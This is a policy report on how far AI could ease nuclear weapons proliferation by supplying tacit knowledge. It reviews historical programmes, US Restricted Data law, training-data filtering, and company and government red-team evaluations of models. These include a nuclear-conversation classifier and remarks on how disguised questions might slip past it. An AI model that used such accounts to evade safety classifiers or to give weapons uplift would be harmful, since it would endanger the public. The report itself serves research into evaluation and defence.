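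In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis adds that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapon designer. He also writes that when the Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, its staff had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but their first two tests still failed.

Each of these cases has another possible explanation. The first Soviet reactor for making plutonium started up only in 1948, a year before the first Soviet test, so a more skilled design team could not have finished much earlier. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that producing the plutonium took a massive effort. Livermore's designers were trying to make weapons unlike those of Los Alamos, so their failures are better evidence about new designs than about old ones. A country starting again would also know that a weapon was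 possible, which the Manhattan Project did not.

It could probably buy some of the skill, too. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a laboratory method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers then built the skill into machines, which laboratories now buy and train people to operate. Weapons work has no such open market, but many of the ordinary industrial skills it uses have also been built into machines that are sold commercially.

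Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, disputes that a disarmed state could quickly rearm. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back in the Bottle?* quotes him as allowing that the writer Jonathan Schell may be right that nobody can erase the knowledge, but saying that a former nuclear power could find it "terribly hard" to relearn the work. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with dismantling its materials and institutions.

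The historical evidence supports a more modest claim than uninvention. MacKenzie and Spinardi say their findings don't rule out someone building a crude device reasonably quickly by taking short cuts. Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, meaning that a programme without it fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer. If that's right, AI that supplied tacit knowledge could at most save a programme time and failures. That could still be important, because the delay gives other governments a chance to act.

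### Managers and rulers

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, attributes slow nuclear weapons programmes to how governments run them. In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) argues that these programmes often fail on their own. He draws on Iraq, Yugoslavia and Argentina, according to a review of his book by the Carnegie Endowment (2013), an American think tank. He concludes that a programme is more likely to fail when its leaders do not direct it towards specific, realistic outcomes.

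According to research Montgomery cites, non-military dictatorships built around one person seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other states but succeed less often. He adds that the states that seek foreign help are often the least able to use it.

Bad management does not always stop a programme, though. By Montgomery's own account, Pakistan's programme was badly run, with damaging competition between its uranium and plutonium branches and almost no oversight of A.Q. Khan, but it still produced nuclear weapons. North Korea, a personal dictatorship, also built them. Attributing failure to bad management also risks reasoning backwards, since it is easy to find mismanagement in any programme that failed.

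### South Africa, Libya and Iraq

South Africa completed six nuclear weapons in the late 1970s and 1980s and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. At most a few hundred people worked on the weapons at any one time. They chose the simplest type, accepted that it would be heavy and inefficient, and are not known to have carried out a full test. Engineers had a first device ready in 1977, before the country's enrichment plant had produced enough highly enriched uranium for it.

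MacKenzie and Spinardi mention South Africa's programme as one that took shortcuts. It also fits Hymans's theory, because its goals were limited and realistic. But the small team had considerable resources, including a uranium industry and scientists who had trained abroad. Dennis argues more generally that newcomers can start without weapons experience but need practical skill in fields such as metallurgy and experimental physics. Many American physicists of the 1930s, for example, had learned soldering and fault-finding from amateur radio. AI would have saved South Africa little time, since its designers were already waiting for fissile material.

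Unlike South Africa, Libya tried to buy its nuclear weapons program. Muammar Gaddafi's government acquired weapon plans and centrifuge equipment from Khan's network, and gave them up in 2003 without having produced any HEU. Khan had apparently promised a complete production system, but Dennis finds it unclear who in Libya could have used it. Gaddafi had a record of buying advanced conventional weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate.

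Libya had problems besides a lack of skill, so its case is not clear proof that plans are useless without skill. Montgomery reports that Gaddafi may have wanted the programme largely as a bargaining chip. If so, he had little reason to spend years training people to make a weapon. Better technical advice from a language model would not have given the country more machinists or made Gaddafi more committed.

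Iraq before 1991 had more money than South Africa, more trained people than Libya and a ruler who badly wanted nuclear weapons. In the 1980s its scientists worked on electromagnetic enrichment, a method the United States had used at Oak Ridge and then abandoned. Dennis suggests that foreign intelligence agencies misread the programme because they assumed Iraq would not repeat the Manhattan Project.

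Hymans argues that this work was making slow progress until May 1987, when Saddam Hussein's cousin Hussein Kamel took it over. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, Kamel abruptly switched the programme to centrifuges and intimidated scientists with unrealistic deadlines. He also relied on black-market suppliers, which exposed the work to foreign scrutiny. In August 1990, two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait, he launched a crash programme to build a bomb. When the Gulf War ended in 1991, Iraq had not produced enough material for one.

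MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute the same failure to a lack of skill. Iraq was unusually successful at buying equipment, but its staff still needed time to learn how to use it. The two explanations are largely compatible, because a manager who suddenly changes the method also discards much of the skill staff spent years acquiring. Neither explanation is certain, since the war ended the programme before anyone could see whether it would recover.

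### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

Allison and Herzog argue that AI may lower the barrier of tacit knowledge. In their worst case, the most advanced models could rival whole teams of weapon designers within a few years, especially by "compressing tacit knowledge". States that once found a weapon too complicated might then think it feasible. This worry is not unusual. For NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, the study team interviewed 32 experts about AI and other new technologies, and listed a greater risk of proliferation and terrorism among the three main dangers. The interviews don't show how large the effect would be.

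"Compression" might work in a few ways. As with Khan's plans, a model could supply a designer's unwritten reasons or help an engineer learn from a failure. Engineers could also use AI to build more skill into software and machines, as manufacturers did with PCR. These are most plausible for skills that somebody could have written down but never did. A model is less useful for manual skills, such as a machinist's, or where the only relevant records are inside existing weapons laboratories.

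It would be unwise to assume that an AI model cannot do original design work. A popular reply to Allison and Herzog was that language models can only recombine existing science, so they could not replace an inventive designer. Allison and Herzog saw in 2025 that this argument was weakening, and it no longer works now that AI systems have solved mathematical problems, in 2026, that people had failed to solve for decades. But unlike a proof, which a computer can check, a part has to be made before a machinist can find out whether it is good enough. A programme with a brilliant AI designer would still need time in the workshop, and each failed attempt might use up scarce material.

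Montgomery's argument about organisations is harder to answer. He says that a new user of a technology needs "absorption capacity", which includes money, organisational maturity and the ability to focus and experiment. Without it, a programme that adopts a new technology can even end up on a worse path. But Montgomery wrote before Allison and Herzog, and his short discussion of AI is mostly about detection. His case against AI as an aid to weapon makers is therefore an analogy with older technologies such as the centrifuge.

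Allison and Herzog reply that states will already have people who can use AI. They base this partly on a comparison with Ukraine's drone racers, who became the core of its military drone operations. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the racers had already practised flying drones, the skill the army needed. Office workers who use chatbots have practised asking questions, but not hands-on work such as machining uranium.

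They do have a good point about adoption, though. Montgomery says that imported technology often fails because it depends on conditions in the place it came from. A language model can adapt its advice to the tools and materials an engineer has, and give it in the engineer's own language. AI agents might also make a programme less dependent on scientists whom a bad manager could frighten or drive away, at least for design and calculation. The people who make the parts would still be exposed to a manager like Hussein Kamel.

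Nobody has measured how much tacit knowledge a model can pass on to a weapons programme. Allison and Herzog include the loss of the tacit-knowledge barrier in their simulations as one reason more states might try to build weapons in secret, but they chose the size of that effect themselves, based on "plausibility rather than precedent".

If the three historical programmes are any guide, AI today would probably help a moderately capable programme more than a very weak or very strong one. South Africa's programme was strong enough that it hardly needed technical advice, while Libya's was too weak to use it. Iraq before 1987 had capable scientists who were making slow progress with a difficult method, and good advice might have saved them years.

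AI could also make such a programme harder to detect. States that lack a skill have sometimes hired foreign experts who have it. Dennis writes that Iran apparently brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers, and after the Cold War the United States paid for programmes to stop former Soviet scientists from selling their skills. Intelligence agencies can look for foreign experts' travel and the payments made to them, so a model that replaced even some of these experts would leave agencies with less evidence to find.

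## Restricted Data and the training of AI models

Some of the design knowledge that an AI system could supply is secret under US law, even if the system worked it out from public sources. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls such knowledge Restricted Data, a category that covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

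The definition depends on the subject of the information, regardless of who produced it or whether an official has ever seen it, which is why lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret". Under the Act's wording, a physicist who works out a weapon design at home has created Restricted Data, just as the Livermore physicists did in the 1960s.

Under the Energy Department's rules, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) in the Code of Federal Regulations, officials presume that new information within the definition is Restricted Data until the department's director of classification decides. But the director cannot classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify private work done outside a government contract. They must do so in writing, and the department must then publish a notice. It is unclear whether the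 information is already secret before one of them signs. The Act suggests that it is, but a company could reasonably argue that the rules make the signature necessary.

The department has rarely used this power. The best-known case is SILEX, the Australian laser enrichment process that GE Hitachi planned to use in its American plant. Secrecy News (2001) reported that the department classified SILEX through a "non-adversarial" process that the owners would not contest, so the law was not tested in court. Officials later recalled at least one other case in which the department classified private work, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

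### Other kinds of control

Ordinary classification is based on a presidential order. An official has to decide that the information needs protection, and FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* explains that the government must normally own or control the information before classifying it. Ordinary classified information can be declassified automatically after a set time, but Restricted Data cannot.

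Unclassified controlled nuclear information is a lower tier, for facts that are not secret but could help someone build a weapon or attack a facility. Officials designate it, and PolicyRisk notes that people need training and an authorised purpose to read it, but not a security clearance.

Export controls restrict the transfer of technology to foreign countries and foreign citizens, whether or not it is secret. They can also apply to a whole AI model without making the information in it secret. In 2026 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with restrictions on access to its Fable model, and the company disabled the most powerful version, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

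### The *Progressive* case

Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, traces the idea of a nuclear secret to the Manhattan Project. D'Agostino (2021), who interviewed Wellerstein about the book, explains the legal category of Restricted Data as a response to a threat that seemed too unusual for ordinary secrecy law. According to FAS's review of the book, the physicist Hans Bethe thought the basic idea of the atomic bomb involved no secrets, but he said of the hydrogen bomb that "this time we have a real secret to protect."

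The only major court case about Restricted Data concerned the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, read public material and interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees to work out how the weapon operates. On 27 February 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* sent his article to the department and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, the government sued on 8 March, and the next day Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication.

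The government admitted that some of the facts were public but argued that the danger lay in "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the same material, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the government from stopping publication in advance. Bethe testified in writing for the government that the public literature did not reveal the article's concepts.

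In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March against publishing the article. He accepted that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get the weapon sooner. He also reasoned that a nuclear war would be irreversible, unlike a wrongful ban, which a later court could correct.

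In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, partly because two government reports had been on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library for years, and both sides agreed that one of them revealed the same concepts as Morland's article. Warren refused. The department had declassified the reports by mistake and later removed them, and he held that this did not put them in the public domain. He also discounted press articles that touched on the concepts, because they were vague and speculative while Morland's account was accurate and complete.

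In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, an amateur researcher who had put together his own account of the weapon. Its publication led the government to drop its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, by the count in *The H-Bomb Case*.

Because the government dropped the case, no higher court ruled on whether "born secret" is constitutional for private work. Warren's decision does not bind other courts. It also leaves open whether the Act alone can justify a ban, since he found that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm and said this would have justified a ban even without the Act. That question matters because most Restricted Data is much less dangerous than the working principle of the hydrogen bomb.

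### Secrets in a model's answers

A language model that combined public facts into an accurate account of a weapon would be doing what Morland did. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, a legal analysis from Princeton, Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" of liability under the Act for such an answer. The Act punishes people who disclose Restricted Data only if they intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or have reason to believe that the disclosure will do either. Warren relied largely on the danger of the article itself to infer that the publishers had such reason. Zhang and Henderson think a court could treat an AI developer the same way, especially one that had publicly warned that its models might become dangerous.

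"High chance" seems too strong, because it rests on one preliminary ruling about one article that its publisher had read and chosen to print. An AI company does not choose each answer, so a court would first have to decide whether the company or the user had communicated the secret. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment likely protects text that people use language models to create. If so, a ban on publishing such text would probably require the kind of proof of harm that Warren demanded.

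Warren also gave weight to the skill needed to recognise the relevant facts and ask the right questions. AI research agents now supply some of that skill to anyone, which could make such combinations much more common. This might eventually weaken the secrecy itself, because officials deciding whether to classify something new must consider whether it is already "readily apparent to knowledgeable observers", and AI could make more facts readily apparent.

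A model might also derive a secret by its own reasoning instead of piecing it together from public sources. The Act makes no exception for independent discovery. Warren gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The definition doesn't require a human author either, so a model's discovery would probably count as Restricted Data.

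It is unclear how anyone would know whether a model had produced Restricted Data. A company without secret information often can't tell a correct design from a plausible mistake, and it is uncertain whether a design that wouldn't work counts as Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations bars people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of apparent secrets in the open literature, so an expert with that access who recognised a correct answer online could not say so publicly.

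### Secrets in a model's weights

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Zhang and Henderson argue that openly released weights might themselves be "born secret" if users could retrieve Restricted Data from them. They think that perhaps only the model's answers would be secret if a company instead kept the weights on its own servers and filtered the answers.

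That distinction is doubtful. The Energy Department defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. Locking documents in a cabinet does not make them unclassified, and it's hard to see why a filter would do so for weights. The filter matters more to whether the company has communicated the secret than to whether it possesses it. A company could argue, however, that weights don't "contain" a fact the way a document does, since engineers cannot reliably identify the numbers that hold it. No court is known to have decided the question.

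The government might find it easier to restrict a model's weights than an article. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about encryption software, which they read as denying protection to code that instructs only a machine, though they note that the case is not binding. A restriction would have to come before release, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

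### Companies that test their own models

To find out whether a model can design a nuclear weapon, a company has to ask it to try, and a good answer might be Restricted Data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, points out that private companies can create Restricted Data by accident and calls the constitutional question unresolved. Employees who asked in order to prevent harm would hardly meet the Act's test of intent, so prosecution seems unlikely. But they would have a document they could not safely share, stored on computers not approved for secrets.

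OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) states that the company used no classified information or Restricted Data when testing for nuclear risks, and that this limited its ability to assess some steps in making a weapon. It concludes that a full evaluation would require help from the Energy Department.

Anthropic has worked with the government instead. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, had been testing Anthropic's Claude models for dangerous nuclear information since April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic and the agency later built a classifier for nuclear conversations. Anthropic did not publish the test findings, so outsiders cannot judge how dangerous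 the models were. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, an industry project, likewise releases material only after experts have reviewed it.

This works for companies with good government contacts. Zhang and Henderson expect smaller developers to reach the same level of capability, and they want the government to publish clear thresholds and a testing procedure. They also doubt whether restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people can soon use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest that governments should in that case concentrate on later steps.

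### Filtering the training data

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In February 2025, OpenAI listed this among its safeguards for deep research, saying that it removes "sensitive content that could enable CBRN [chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear] proliferation". It did not say how much it removes or how well this works for nuclear topics. Deep research also searches the web, so it could read material online that the filter had kept out of its training.

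The best evidence that filtering can work comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which automatic filters had removed text about biological threats. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing required and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt.

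This result may not carry over well to nuclear weapons. The study tested knowledge of particular biological facts, many of them found in specialised papers. Much of the physics and engineering behind a nuclear weapon is in ordinary textbooks, and the Energy Department presumes that basic science is unclassified. A developer could filter out discussions of weapon design, but filtering out nuclear physics would spoil the model for reactor engineers. A larger model that reasons well might work out a weapon design from open knowledge, as the Livermore physicists did. The study's models were far too small to test this.

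Developers also don't know exactly what to remove. The government cannot give most of them a list of nuclear secrets, because the list would itself be secret. They have to filter by subject, which removes harmless text along with dangerous text and probably misses facts that seem harmless on their own.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had nuclear secrets, a classifier to stop it from revealing them is pointless. This would be right if models could only repeat what they had read, but a model might also work out a secret from open sources, as Morland did.

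### Commercial models in the weapons laboratories

The US nuclear weapons laboratories now use commercial AI models alongside secret weapons data. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists there and at the other two weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that Los Alamos uses the supercomputers involved to process nuclear weapons testing data.

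The Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, applies a similar approach to government science more widely. The order directs the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform, and to use it to train scientific models and AI agents. The mission's subjects include nuclear fission and fusion. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

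The order requires the platform to follow classification rules, which limits what the department can put into a widely shared model. A provision that Congress added to the U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025) requires the department to check documents containing national security information for Restricted Data before releasing them. Weapons records therefore cannot become open training data just because they are old.

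Khlaaf also objects to these partnerships. In a 2025 interview with *Wired*, she questioned whether largely unregulated private companies should have access to such sensitive national security data. The government argues that it needs the companies' expertise as well as its own, because they build the most capable models but only the government knows the secrets needed to test them properly. Wendin Smith of the National Nuclear Security Administration told Axios there was a "national security imperative" to find out whether AI could produce nuclear or radiological risks.

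Khlaaf's objection is more serious for some arrangements than for others. If a laboratory runs its own copy of a model on an isolated network, the company need not see what scientists type into it. The risk is greater if company staff help adapt the model to weapons work, because they may have to see some of the data. A model trained on Restricted Data would probably be classified itself, so the laboratory could not lawfully return it for commercial use. But the public cannot easily check such arrangements, because most of the details are also secret.

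Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the Livermore laboratory, worries more about accidents than about secrets. A bad AI summary in a high-hazard nuclear facility could affect what protective equipment workers use or whether a job goes ahead. The group also fears that tools meant to shorten the time between experiments will push staff to work faster than a facility can safely support.

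## Testing AI models for nuclear uplift, and the comparison with biological and chemical risk

Secrecy law limits what a company can test for itself, so published nuclear tests mostly measure a model's knowledge. Uplift is harder to measure. It is the increase in someone's chance of completing a task when they can use an AI system on top of everything else available to them:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with AI and other tools}) - P(\text{success with other tools alone})$$

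How much uplift a model gives depends on the person, the task and the other tools available. A clear explanation of fission gives a physicist no uplift. It might help a student pass an exam, but a student without uranium would be no closer to a weapon. A model with mediocre exam scores could still save a weapons programme months by finding a mistake in the programme's computer code.

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which researchers give the model to one group, give a similar group only the internet, and compare the results. Exams are cheaper and can still help rule out a dangerous ability. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, Anthropic calls most of its tests "rule-out" tests. A model that fails one probably lacks the ability, but a pass only means that the test can't rule the ability out.

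Testers also have to choose which other tools to compare a new model with. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline, while Anthropic uses those available in 2023. A fixed year seems sensible because if companies compared each new model with everything available today, including rivals' models, each one might appear to add almost nothing even if AI as a whole had added a lot.

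### OpenAI's tests of o1

In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) published fairly detailed nuclear and radiological tests of o1, an early reasoning model. Current models are far more capable, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the methods show how hard such testing is.

In the first test, nine specialists with government or industry experience tried to get help with steps in making a weapon from a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. They rated each conversation as low, medium, high or critical risk, and OpenAI sent any rated high or above to further experts. In the final ratings, 32 of the 42 conversations were low risk and 10 were medium. Four had first been rated high, and the further experts lowered all of them. OpenAI did not describe a similar review of conversations first rated low, so the process was better at catching ratings that were too high than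 ratings that were too low.

The other two tests were multiple choice, and Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT, wrote the questions. The first had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics relevant to proliferation, and o1 beat the older GPT-4o by 20%. The second had 87 harder questions that required calculation, expert knowledge or tacit knowledge, on subjects ranging from dirty bombs to enrichment. The released version of o1 scored 70%.

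That 70% is hard to interpret because OpenAI reported no expert scores for the nuclear questions, so readers can't tell whether o1 did better or worse than a nuclear engineer would. When OpenAI gave o1 a similar test of tacit knowledge in biology, it reported that the median expert scored 57% and a consensus of experts 80%. Multiple-choice questions also include the right answer among the options, while someone trying to work out why an experiment failed has no such list to choose from.

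OpenAI concluded that the released model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, and rated the risk low. The rating was low partly because the released version refused every request that the experts had rated medium or high. The tests had no control group working without the model, so the experts estimated the uplift from experience.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear risk

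In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework and moved nuclear and radiological risk from its "tracked" categories to its "research" categories. OpenAI tests for a tracked risk before each major release and must have safeguards ready if a model crosses a threshold. For a research category, it promises only to study the threat and develop better tests. A tracked risk has to meet five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a way in which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
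- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could include thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: the same actor could not already cause the harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

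OpenAI does not say which of these criteria nuclear risk fails to meet. A nuclear explosion is severe and immediate. The company's main explanation is that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which suggests that the risk fails the second criterion. It also mentions physical barriers such as access to fissile material, which make it doubtful that the risk meets the first criterion for some actors.

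The fourth criterion depends on who is building the weapon. If a technologically advanced state builds one, the threat is plausible but not new, because such states could do it without AI. A terrorist group with a nuclear weapon would be a new threat, but AI is unlikely to help the group obtain the material. The harder case is a state like Iraq in the 1980s, which had money and scientists but was making slow progress. AI might plausibly help such a state build a weapon that it would otherwise have failed to build, which would satisfy all the criteria except measurability.

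So the reclassification is weak evidence that the risk is low. OpenAI says it still trains its models to refuse dangerous nuclear requests and checks that they do. It also says it would tighten safeguards, in consultation with the US government, if a model became capable enough. But it has no published test result that would trigger the tighter safeguards.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, takes much the same position. It divides chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk into three tiers but defines the upper two only by biological and chemical threats, so a model could not reach them by giving a state substantial help with a nuclear weapon.

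That document also sets a lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A dirty bomb would probably not kill thousands of people, but cleaning up a city centre could plausibly cost $1 billion. Radiological risk therefore fits this definition more easily than OpenAI's own, although the company has no tier for it either.

### The classified tests of Claude

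Anthropic took the opposite approach and left nuclear testing to the government. It reports that it runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and has had a formal partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) since February 2024. According to Axios, the agency's specialists started by red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, which meant trying to make it reveal dangerous information. The NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, so even the company may not know exactly what its models got right.

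After a year of this work, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a safeguard. The NNSA drew up a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list in a form it could lawfully share with Anthropic staff, who used it to build a classifier for conversations with Claude.

Testing the classifier was awkward because the NNSA could not show Anthropic its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations. So Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. The two organizations then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

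In preliminary tests in 2025, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, labelling 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Anthropic then began running it on a share of real conversations. It caught some deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's red team, who did not know it was running. It also flagged harmless conversations about nuclear weapons when the Middle East was in the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as discussion of current events.

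Heidy Khlaaf objects that a classifier is pointless if Claude never learned any nuclear secrets, and her objection also applies to the red teaming. If the specialists got nothing dangerous out of Claude 3 Sonnet, the model might have been too weak, and their list of indicators might miss what a stronger model could reveal. Anthropic defends the classifier by arguing that models are becoming more capable and somebody has to watch for dangerous knowledge. That is a good reason to build the tool early, but it also means the NNSA would have to keep testing new models and updating the indicators.

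### What the classifier's scores imply

Anthropic did not publish the number of benign prompts, but its percentages reveal their share. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, the classifier got 94.8% of that share right and all of the rest:

$$0.948\,p + (1-p) = 0.962, \qquad p = \frac{0.038}{0.052} \approx 0.73$$

About 73% of the prompts were therefore concerning. If there were some 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were benign.

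The classifier got all 80 benign prompts right, which is encouraging but compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any false-positive rate from zero to about 3.7%. If it wrongly flagged a share *f* of benign prompts, it would get 80 independent ones right with probability $(1-f)^{80}$, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3.7%. The true rate may well be near the bottom of that range, but the flags about the Middle East show that it is above zero in real use.

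This matters because real misuse is presumably very rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users have a million conversations about nuclear subjects and 10 of them are serious attempts to get help with a weapon. The classifier would catch 9 or 10 of these, and the number of false alarms would depend almost entirely on *f*:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
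| 3.7% | 37,000 | about 1 in 3,900 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 1 in 110 |
| 0.001% | 10 | about 1 in 2 |

Anthropic would need to test about 300,000 benign prompts without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.001%. The classifier's 96.2% accuracy on the test set is also a poor guide to its performance in practice, because most of the test prompts were concerning, while most real traffic is benign.

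The second system could greatly reduce the number of false alarms. If it dismissed 99% of them in the worst case and kept all the real alarms, about 370 false alarms would remain, or roughly 39 for every real one. Human analysts could read that many conversations carefully, but not 37,000. A company that automatically banned everyone the classifier flagged would ban many students and journalists.

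The 94.8% detection rate was measured on prompts that Anthropic wrote, whereas a real weapons programme would try to make its questions look innocent. But a serious user would probably ask many questions, and the classifier might need to catch only one of them.

### The break with the US government

On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety dispute* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was about Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, not about nuclear proliferation.

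Trump gave agencies six months, until late August, to phase out Anthropic's technology. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quotes an NNSA spokesperson who said the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology." The order would seem to cover the nuclear tests, since specialists cannot red team Claude without using it, but it is unclear from public statements whether the tests stopped.

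Some other government testing went ahead, so the order did not end all cooperation on national security. In June, an unnamed American official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had used the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). That month Trump also signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. That vetting could include nuclear tests, but only for companies that choose to take part.

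ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) covers a separate ban, which the government imposed in June and lifted a few weeks later, so the improvement in relations over the summer does not settle the matter either.

Anthropic can keep running the classifier without the NNSA, but without new guidance the classifier's list of indicators will become outdated. By July the company was advertising for analysts to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*). Unless those analysts have access to secret information, they will face the same limits OpenAI faced when it tested o1.

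### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons compared

Both companies put biological weapons first. The table compares the three kinds of weapon in broad terms, and each entry has exceptions.

| | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Kilograms of HEU or plutonium | Small samples that can multiply | Larger amounts, often of chemicals with civilian uses |
| Equipment | Enrichment or reprocessing plants, or a successful theft | Mostly ordinary laboratory equipment | Laboratory or industrial chemical equipment |
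| Tacit skill | High, across many trades | High, but perhaps within reach of a small team | Moderate to high |
| Scale of harm | Tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths from one weapon | Anything from no deaths to millions, if a disease spreads | Usually local, up to thousands of deaths |
| Detectability | Fairly good during the production of material | Poor | Between the other two |
| Ease of measuring uplift | Poor, because the work is secret, slow and tied to controlled material | Best, because harmless organisms can stand in for dangerous ones | Possible, but companies give it less attention |

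AI is more worrying in biology than in nuclear weapons mainly because knowledge and skill are a larger part of what stops a biological attacker. A group that learned everything about a dangerous virus might be able to buy most of what it needed, while one that learned everything about nuclear weapons would still lack the fissile material. OpenAI adds that an especially dangerous new biological agent could kill millions of people, and that society has few defences against one.

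The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a useful test of this comparison because it had money and trained scientists, and was interested in all three kinds of weapon in the 1990s. Its nerve gas killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. It also looked for uranium in Australia but never came close to a nuclear weapon. The cult could obtain biological materials and equipment, so the failure of its biological attacks suggests that the obstacle was a lack of skill, which an AI system might help overcome.

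Some people may already be trying to use AI to develop biological weapons. PBS News (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*, reported in September that the company had stopped users whose research could have led to such weapons.

Biology also has the best evidence on uplift, because researchers can run controlled trials with harmless tasks. To test Opus 4.6, Anthropic split 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology into two groups, one with the model and one with only the internet. They had up to 20 hours over three days to plan a new kind of biological work. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly agree that any one plan was likely to succeed.

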